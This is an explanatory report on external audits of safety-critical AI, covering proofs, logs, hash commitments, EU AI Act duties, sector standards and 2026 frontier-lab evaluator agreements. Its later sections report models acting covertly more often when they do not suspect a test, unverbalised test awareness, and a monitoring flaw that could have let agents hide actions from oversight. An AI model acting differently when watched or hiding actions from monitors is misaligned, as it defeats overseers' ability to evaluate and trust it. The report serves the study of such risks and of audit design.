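# Auditing safety-critical AI: proofs, runtime logs, and audits that are offline, reproducible and non-interactive

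## What an external audit of a safety-critical AI system involves

In an external audit of an AI system, an outside auditor tests a developer's claims about the system against evidence and reports a conclusion. The developer is the organisation that built the system or only operates it. The evidence may be a mathematical proof, a record of what the system did, a copy of the system that the auditor can run, or cryptographic evidence that a certain computation took place. Some of this evidence is a file that anyone can check on a laptop, but an auditor can see some of it only with the help of the developer's staff and servers.

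Audits matter most where a failure can do great harm. John Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) gives the customary definition of a safety-critical system as one that could kill people, cost a great deal of money or badly damage the environment if it failed. This definition depends only on the consequences of failure, so it covers more than pacemakers and reactors. Knight includes the emergency telephone service and the software engineers use to calculate whether a bridge will stand, since an error in the calculation can lead to a flaw in the bridge. According to IEEE's *Safety Critical*, the duties of those who make such systems include producing evidence of reliability before deployment.

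Evidence is of little use without a criterion for interpreting it. Knight gives the example of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, whose planned shutdown software passed only 48% of its test cases. Reports counted the other 52% as failures, but for many of those tests nobody could determine whether the system had passed.

### Written programs and learned programs

The primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340 is a conventional safety-critical system. It runs to 132,000 lines in the programming language C, and it stands between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the aircraft. Engineers write such code, or generate it from a design that they have drawn up, and another engineer can read it. Take two lines of the kind that such programs contain:

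`B = (X == 0);`
`if (!B) { Y = 1 / X; }`

The program records in B whether X is zero, and divides by X only if it is not. A reader can see that these lines never divide by zero, and software can check this in larger programs. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, an account by the tool's makers at École Normale Supérieure, reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the whole A340 program free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. The analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. It covered only run-time errors, so it would not have caught a mistake that moved the rudder the wrong way without causing one.

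*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a neural network that decides how hard a car brakes behind another car. The network receives the gap between the cars and the speed at which the gap is changing, and returns an acceleration. It replaces the conventional controller's single instruction, to brake at a constant rate $B$, with a long calculation.

The calculation consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the products and a constant, replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the result on to further units. With invented numbers, one unit might compute

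$$\max(0,\; 0.83\,v - 0.41\,p + 0.07)$$

where $v$ is the speed and $p$ the gap. The multipliers are the network's weights (people usually count the added constants among them), and a large network has billions. No engineer chose 0.83. A training program began with random weights, compared the network's outputs with the desired outputs in a set of examples, shifted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this until the error was small.

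Nobody can check a learned system line by line. An auditor can redo every multiplication with the weight file, but the file has no line that somebody wrote to mean "brake when the gap is short". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes such systems as gaining their capability "by learning rather than design". The *Concept Paper* from EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, lists "limits to human comprehension" of a model's behaviour among the problems that certification must address.

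An AI system can be deterministic even when people cannot read its logic. In slides on its roadmap, the FAA (2024) separates learned AI, whose training has ended and which the agency treats as a deterministic algorithm, from learning AI, which can keep changing while it operates. When the weights are frozen, an auditor has a fixed object to examine but no written account of what it does across all its possible inputs. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) writes that people could trace the logic of older software but have to characterise the behaviour of a statistical system from the outside.

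It can still be possible to prove things about a network that people can't read, because the network is an explicit mathematical function and one can state a property of it exactly. If a car is closing on the one in front at speed $v$ and brakes at rate $B$, the gap shrinks by $v^2/2B$ before the car stops closing. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. A car that starts with a larger gap, and brakes at least that hard, never hits the one in front. Komendantskaya therefore requires the network to command braking at rate $B$ or harder whenever the gap exceeds $v^2/2B$. This is a toy rule, since a car that obeyed it would brake however far ahead the other car was, but it is precise enough for a machine to check.

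### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the car's developer claims that the car keeps its distance. An auditor might receive any of the following.

- A proof: does the stated property hold for every input in its scope, including inputs that nobody has ever tried?
- A runtime log, or trace, which is a time-ordered record of one run: what did the system do on that occasion?
- A re-runnable artefact, such as the weights together with the code and the test data: does the developer's reported result come out again when somebody else runs the same thing?
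- Cryptographic evidence of a computation: did this program, with these weights, really produce this output?

These kinds of evidence do not substitute for one another. A proof about the braking network covers every gap and speed in its scope, but it applies to a mathematical function and doesn't account for a dirty sensor that the actual car may have. A log of one drive captures the effects of the dirty sensor but covers only that drive. Re-running a test confirms that the developer reported its score honestly, though the test may still have been a poor one. Cryptographic evidence ties an output to a computation but doesn't show that the output is right.

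Logs have become more important as AI systems have begun to take many steps with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability one of its principles for such agents, whose decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after the run. It asks developers to record inputs, the tools the agent called and with what parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. "Authorised parties" is a narrower group than the public, which affects who can repeat an audit.

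Cryptographic evidence depends on hash functions. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any length; SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one weight out of a billion in the last decimal place gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify a file. A developer can publish the hash of its weights in January without revealing the weights. An auditor who receives a weight file in June can compute its hash and compare it with the published one to check that the file is the same. A hash published in advance in this way is called a commitment. An auditor can use it to verify the content of the file, but not to determine whether the weights are any good or whether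 the product on sale uses them.

Connecting the file to a computation requires a further step. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the developer and auditor load the model, test code and test data into a sealed-off part of a processor. The processor runs the tests and issues the results with an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what it ran that includes hashes of the weights and code. Zero-knowledge proofs serve a similar purpose using mathematics instead of special hardware.

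### Offline, reproducible, non-interactive

Three terms describe the different conditions under which an auditor works with evidence. An audit is offline if the auditor works on material the developer has handed over, with no live connection to the developer's systems. It is reproducible if a second auditor gets the same result from the same material. It is non-interactive if the developer delivers one evidence package and answers no further questions.

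An audit can be offline, reproducible or non-interactive without being all three. People tend to treat these properties as the same because the neatest audits have all of them.

| Form of audit | Offline | Reproducible | Non-interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the system through the developer's live interface | No | Only while the developer keeps the same version running and its answers do not vary | No |
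| Inspecting weights on an isolated machine in a sealed room, with the developer's staff on hand | Yes | Only if a second auditor gets the same access and the same answers from the staff | No |
| Spot-checking a delivered log without noting which entries were checked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Checking a package with a tool that must fetch a signing key from the developer's server | No | Yes, while the server runs | Yes |
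| Checking a published proof certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An audit can be offline but still interactive. An auditor working in a sealed room with no network connection may still depend on the developer to explain the file format, say which of several files went into the product, and explain away odd results. A spot-check done without the developer is not reproducible if the auditor's carelessness prevents anyone from repeating the work.

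A proof certificate is a file that a small program, the proof checker, uses to confirm that a proof is correct. Anyone who has the certificate, the checker and the statement to be proven can check the proof without anything else from other people.

### Why auditors want them, and the model of proof-carrying code

The idea of shipping a proof with a program is about thirty years old. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula considers how an operating system can safely run fast code from an outside supplier inside its own most protected memory, where the code might read or overwrite something it should not. He proposes that the supplier prove the code is safe. He calls a cryptographic signature weak assurance because it shows only who signed the code, and even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

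The user of the code first publishes a safety policy, which consists of rules for which operations the code may perform and under what conditions, and an interface specifying what the code may assume when it starts and what must be true when it ends. The producer then goes through its program instruction by instruction and derives one long logical formula, the verification condition. For example, an instruction that loads a value from memory adds the requirement that the program may read that address. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer finds a proof of the formula, by any method and however much work it takes, and ships it with the program. The user derives the formula again from the received program and runs a simple checker to confirm that the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the user can run the program any number of times with no further checks.

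An attacker gains nothing by altering the program in transit. The user will usually derive a different formula from the altered program, so the old proof will no longer fit and the checker will reject the package. In the rare case where the altered program still passes, it is safe too. The user has to trust only its own checker and the soundness of its own policy. The checker can be very small. Necula reports that a naive implementation of its core rules takes a couple of pages of code.

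The method is offline because the user checks the package "without consulting any external agents", reproducible because any other user with the same policy gets the same verdict, and non-interactive because the producer has nothing left to explain. Having the producer supply the proof also saves the user a great deal of work, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried the method on small programs that filter network traffic. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds and was done once per program. This arrangement suits an auditor with a small budget and a developer with a large one.

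Necula and Lee, however, named proof generation as the main practical difficulty. Necula thought that proving finished programs this way was unlikely to scale to realistic sizes, and he put more hope in compilers that would write the proof while translating the program. The method also guarantees only what the policy states. Komendantskaya, who wants to extend it to programs that contain a neural network, splits the task into three proofs. In the car, the first would show that the network brakes hard enough, but only in terms of inputs and outputs scaled to lie between -1 and 1. The second would show that this still holds when those values are converted back into metres and metres per second, and the third that a car braking this way does not collide.

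Besides cost, confidentiality is a reason for both sides to want evidence that stands on its own. A developer does not want its weights to leak, and an auditor who sends test questions through a live interface reveals them to the developer. *Attestable Audits* aims to keep the weights secret from the auditor, and to keep the audit data secret from the developer to prevent "cheating". An offline audit protects the test questions by keeping them on the auditor's machine, but it also requires putting the weights there, which is why developers offer sealed rooms.

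Few people who fly in an aircraft or buy a car could judge a proof or a log themselves. Dykstra observes that formal schemes for evaluating the security of computer products arose to give buyers structured evidence from third parties about security they could not assess alone. Buyers must then trust the third party, but an auditor can be careless or depend on the developer for its next contract. If a rival auditor can repeat the work, the public need not take the first one's word. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, includes a similar requirement in its definition of a formal method, which has to yield "something a second, independent tool could check". A logical derivation meets this requirement, but a coloured map of the words on which a model placed most weight does not, however persuasive it looks. Confidentiality makes audits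 harder to repeat because it limits who may see the material.

The remaining reason is that a developer that answers questions one at a time learns from each question what the auditor suspects, and can shape the next answer to fit. It can do this without lying outright, by choosing which log to produce, or by repairing only the fault that the auditor is about to find and leaving related faults in place. The developer can't adapt its answers in this way if it must deliver everything at once and publish a hash of the package before the auditor picks the tests.

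## What laws and standards require to be recorded and audited

As of October 2026, very few outside auditors can compel a developer to deliver an evidence package. An auditor without a public mandate gets only what its contract with the developer provides. The European Union has written detailed rules on AI records, but the main duties do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, the federal plans for outside audits of the largest AI companies consist of a bill and a voluntary promise. Aviation and road transport have older, binding rules, written mostly for conventional programs.

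### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring or the control of electricity supply. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under a law listed in Annex I. Medical devices and lifts are examples of such products.

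*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. An auditor in 2030 could therefore examine a newly made medical device whose maker has no duty under the Act to log anything. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

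The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. Section B contains aircraft, cars and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery. The requirements apply to these products only through the rules of their own sectors.

| System | Do the Act's logging duties apply? | From | Who assesses the system before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification of people at a distance by their faces (Annex III) | Yes, with a minimum list of fields | 2 December 2027 | An outside body, or the developer itself if it has followed official European standards |
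| Safety component in the electricity supply (Annex III) | Yes | 2 December 2027 | The developer itself |
| Medical device (Annex I, Section A) | Yes | 2 August 2028 | An outside body, where medical-device law requires one |
| Industrial machine (Annex I, Section B) | Through requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 | Whoever machinery law designates |
| Aircraft or car (Annex I, Section B) | Only as far as sector rules adopt them | No fixed date | The aviation or vehicle authority |

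The braking network from the previous section would therefore fall outside the Act's own logging duty, even though a car that fails to brake is obviously dangerous.

### Logs, documents and access to the model

*Article 12*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the new dates, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The logs must cover events relevant to recognising when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, to the developer's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation using the system. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who was involved in verifying the result.

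Recording events is a separate duty from keeping the records. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require the seller of a system and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The seller must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An auditor who arrives a year after an accident may therefore find a full description of the system but no logs from the day of the accident.

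The technical documentation is the closest thing in the Act to an evidence package. It must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities enough information to judge whether it does. It includes the system's design, its training data, the test procedures and metrics, and dated test reports signed by the person responsible. Small and some medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified form instead, which outside assessors must accept. The documentation does not have to include a proof, the weights or a re-runnable copy of the tests.

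An assessor can go beyond the documents, but only step by step. The Act calls the outside assessor a notified body. This is an organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a member state has designated for the work. *Annex VII*, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act website, sets out what a notified body may demand:

1. It examines the technical documentation. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
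2. It may require further evidence or further tests from the developer. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests of its own.
3. It may obtain the trained model, including its parameters, if it gives reasons and has first exhausted every other reasonable way of checking. Trade-secret law still applies.

The sequence protects the network's weights, which are the developer's most valuable file. It works well for auditors who test the system, since testing doesn't require seeing inside it, but badly for auditors who check proofs about the weights, since they need the weights and the notified body gets them last. A developer that wants to rely on a proof can hand over the weights sooner.

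After certification, a notified body also periodically audits the developer's quality management. It has access to the premises where the developer designs and tests its systems, and may test a certified system again. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body at present. The developer of a system that controls the electricity supply, for example, assesses itself. For products in Section A of Annex I, the older product law determines whether a notified body is needed, and the European Union made clear in 2026 that adding a high-risk AI component does not on its own oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

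Public authorities have much stronger rights. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff, and order it to retain data and give access to its AI systems. The Office may appoint independent auditors to help. A company that refuses an inspection risks penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. These powers cover AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, along with systems, such as chatbots, that are built on the developer's own general-purpose model. Within this second group, the amendment leaves critical infrastructure and Annex I products, such as medical devices, to national authorities.

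All of this depends on the developer being available to respond. The AI Office can demand oral explanations on the spot, and a notified body can keep asking for more tests. The Act does not require developers to make an offline or non-interactive audit possible, though it does not prevent one.

### The standards for logs

Article 12 is short because the EU leaves technical detail to standards bodies. Once the EU has recognised a European standard as "harmonised", authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the law. Two logging standards are being developed, and they depend on each other.

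ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for AI system logging. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was scheduled from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the text had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international standard and connects it to the EU AI Act. Smith stressed that neither was final. According to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*, the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and the publication date is 30 May 2027. If that date holds, developers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt.

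*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, outlines the drafts. Under these drafts, a system writes log entries during routine operation, when an automatic check runs, and when a person intervenes. For an error, the entry includes the error code, its severity, the operation that failed, any retries and how the system recovered. The log also includes time stamps and component identifiers. An outside party may read logs only if it has permission and can store them securely and delete them afterwards.

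The ISO draft offers a sample data structure but imposes no fixed format, so it can be used for a lift as well as a cancer scanner. However, two developers can both comply and still produce logs that the same program cannot read, and an auditor then needs the developers' help to interpret them.

### What counts as evidence in aircraft and cars

Aviation has used written evidence for decades. Under DO-178C, an aircraft software standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA, developers write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test the code against them. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Authorities review these records and can trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

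A neural network breaks this chain because nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. A network runs the same few lines of multiplication and addition for every input, so a handful of tests can run all of them and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, allows mathematical proofs to replace some tests. The developer has to justify that its method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proven, and state and defend every assumption. The developer must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about source code does not show that the processor and its wiring behave as expected. DO-333 later provided for work like the A340 analysis in the previous section, but it still assumes that people have written requirements and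 can trace them into a program. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been drafting a separate document, ED-324/ARP6983, for learned systems.

For cars, the most concrete duty is to record events. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help. Such a car must record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a time stamp and identifies the software version. After a crash, an investigator can use these entries to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The entries do not include the gap to the car in front or the braking force, so the investigator could not use them to check whether the network obeyed the rule about $v^2/2B$. For approval, the manufacturer must submit safety documentation and the car must pass physical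 tests, which a proof cannot replace.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a voluntary specification under which the manufacturer assembles an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI in a vehicle is safe enough. That evidence can include a proof, but among these documents only DO-333 explicitly allows a proof to replace a test.

### Audits of frontier developers

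Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have recently publicly accepted the idea of outside audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Under the accord, as the National Law Review describes it, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have both an internal team and an independent external auditor check that the monitoring works, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the reports.

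The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and the company may choose and pay its own auditor. The accord does not specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, which methods to use or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The National Law Review regards these omissions as understandable in a short text but as the accord's main weakness.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of whether AI companies' safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* by CBS News. Companies would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. The bill's sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the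 whole bill.

At the state level, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-licensed private bodies certify AI developers, and certified developers would have a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would create a public register of AI auditors through which people could report auditors' misconduct. The register would at least make an auditor's poor record visible to the next client, though enrolment would not show that an auditor is competent.

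### Which record settles which claim

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 requires logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim, so an auditor may not know what to look for. Suppose a supplier claims that a doctor reviews every dose its system recommends. A log of each recommendation and each click on "approve" plausibly satisfies Article 12, because it contains events relevant to monitoring, but it does not show whether the doctor opened the patient's chart before clicking. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised.

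The vague wording is defensible, since legislators could hardly list the right events for every kind of product. The draft standards do not list them either, and rely on the developer's own risk management to identify the events worth logging. A developer who has overlooked a danger will probably not log the events that would reveal it, but will still comply.

Even the one detailed list in Article 12 does not require enough information to test some important claims. A system for remote biometric identification must record the inputs that led to a match, but it need not record the inputs to searches that found nothing. An auditor could not use a log that meets only this minimum to test a claim that the system rarely misses a wanted person. The log must also identify who took part in verifying a match but not what they concluded, so it need not show how many matches were wrong.

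The American texts leave a similar gap for auditors. Under the White House accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as the company itself intended. The FRONTIER Act would set a test of acceptable catastrophic risk, which is closer to a claim about the world, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same evidence met it. Under any of these rules, the auditor and the developer have to agree on a narrower claim, and on the records that would refute it, before the audit begins.

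## Stating the claim and getting access to the evidence

The claim "our system is safe" is too vague to audit. Zhao defines when a claim about an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as email, is auditable. Before any verdict, the parties must fix the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Zhao borrows the idea from professional assurance work, where a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence for a conclusion is available.

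### Rewriting a vague claim

Zhao's worked example uses invented records from a firm whose agent summarises files and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This claim doesn't specify which emails it covers, what period it applies to, what counts as approval, or where an approval would appear.

The auditable version of the claim is that, from 1 to 31 March 2026, every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Before such an email goes out, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. Three different systems keep records that bear on the claim. The agent writes its own log, a separate server logs the permissions, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, logs the deliveries.

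The auditor reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one email in scope broke the policy. It is supported if they show that the logs captured every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Suppose the gateway delivered an email on 6 March for which the server has no permission on record. A user had clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window, but P-7 requires a permission from the server, so the email contradicts the claim, provided the permission log is complete for the relevant period. If the firm had lost that part of the log while moving its files, the verdict would be undecidable, since somebody may have granted a permission that is no longer recorded. Zhao would have the auditor report the loss as a separate fault in record-keeping.

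The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents at once. No record can show whether that person understood what they were approving. If the firm passes the audit and keeps advertising that a person approves every external email, it claims more than the auditor checked. Zhao has not yet tested the method by planting known violations in a set of records and counting how many verdicts auditors get right.

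Zhao wrote the definition for agents, but it also suits the braking network from the first section. The policy is that section's toy rule for when the network must brake. The scope is a stated range of gaps and speeds rather than a period of time. The records are the weight file and a proof certificate, and the decision rule is that the proof checker must accept the certificate for those weights.

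### What each level of access lets an auditor establish

The auditor then has to obtain the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly forty kinds of access that a frontier developer could grant, from a model connection to casual conversations with employees. An earlier conference paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), had already argued that auditors need more than the public interface. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

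Black-box access means that the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, as a customer can. This is often enough to refute a claim. If a developer claims that its chatbot never explains how to make a nerve agent, one transcript of it doing so proves the claim false. Black-box access is much less useful for supporting a claim. An auditor could query the braking network at a million combinations of gap and speed and still not know what it does between them. The auditor also has to trust that customers get the same version and that the developer isn't collecting the test questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user.

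A deeper interface lets the auditor change the conditions of the test. The developer might provide several versions of the model, the numerical scores behind each word it produces, and a switch that turns off the filters on its inputs and outputs. The developer might also provide a variant without the usual safety training, which helps the auditor find out whether a model that refuses a question about explosives could still answer it. Fine-tuning access lets the auditor train the model further to see what it could be made to do. People often call this intermediate access grey-box.

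The interface may also show the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Several recent models have written there that they seemed to be in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on whether such thoughts affect behaviour, which Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate at which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor using the public interface could not have edited the model's reasoning, and would have seen o3 behave better than it does when it does not suspect a test.

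Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume this effect is always present and always matters, but the published figures do not show this for every model. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test awareness in two of its models, it found only some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. The effect is also irrelevant to a small network that takes two numbers and returns a third.

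White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network's units compute while processing a particular input. The auditor can use the weights to attempt a proof or to check the file against a published hash, and can use the activations to look for things the model does not write down. In Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, the model showed awareness of being tested without putting it into words at a rate of 6.5%, and put that awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. The larger figure is an estimate that depends on how well Anthropic's tools interpret activations. Even with this access, the auditor has to trust that the developer has deployed these weights and no others.

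An auditor can use training data and code to learn how the model came to behave as it does. The auditor can search the data for the questions used in a safety test, since a model trained on them will score too well, and can check whether training rewarded behaviour that the developer says it discouraged. The auditor still can't be sure that the developer disclosed every training run. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking the declared runs against records of how much computing power the developer used, but they consider this technically difficult.

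An auditor can use internal documents and staff interviews to check whether the company follows its own rules. They may show, for example, that managers released a model before a required test had finished, which the auditor couldn't learn from the weights. Decision logs, incident reports and interviews also help the auditor choose what to examine. A developer has many models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and an accurate report on the best-behaved one can mislead readers about the company. At this level of access, the auditor depends on employees being candid. An evidence package delivered in advance also can't include interviews in which the auditor asks follow-up questions.

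### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and independence into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues give the costs with "very high uncertainty", and the dates, which depend on investment, are their estimates from January 2026.

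| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; a deeper interface to one system and some documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to one or more systems, internal records, interviews | That the parts sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
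| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

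The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice because only a few engagements had reached it by the end of 2025. One was a review by the evaluation nonprofit METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Some professions would not call work at this level an audit. A typical conclusion is that the auditor found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The claim that the system cannot do so would still be undecidable under Zhao's rule.

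At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one in use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not determined fraud.

The obstacles to the two highest levels are partly technical. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of all the company's computing that would reveal a large secret training run. AAL-4 requires hardware that can prove what it ran, and auditors would destroy samples of chips to look for tampering. Companies would also have to let outsiders examine any decision they make. The paper's summary calls both levels not yet feasible, but a later passage describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and only AAL-4 as infeasible.

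Many of these authors work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, including Apollo Research and METR. Apollo also wrote its case for white-box access together with AVERI, the institute where Brundage works. The two documents are therefore not independent endorsements of deep access, and both come from people whose work would benefit from it.

### What evaluators obtained in 2026

A pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August provided evidence for the value of deep access. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring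 system. OpenAI said it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI controlled the conditions of access. Its staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The company received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

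Publication rights then became the main dispute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

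The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are more generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the withheld material. Other evaluators have stricter terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has a narrow task and needs approval to publish.

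Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the network's units connect. Without the architecture, an auditor cannot recompute the network's output from the weights, let alone prove anything about it. An audit on these terms would also lack the white-box access that AAL-3 requires.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

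Apollo will assess four claims, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single authenticated attempt would contradict this claim. To support it, Apollo would need records of all internal use in the period and an agreed definition of an attempt. The company has promised access to selected models and to behaviour that its monitoring systems have flagged. That may be enough to find an attempt, but checking only flagged behaviour can't rule out attempts that the monitors missed.

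The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that evaluators will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

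Access to staff is harder to secure by contract. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that became public in October. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says the company had suspected them of leaking information about model architectures to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Korbak says the company accused him of using unsanctioned channels. He also says talking to METR was part of his job, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which cites an Associated Press report.

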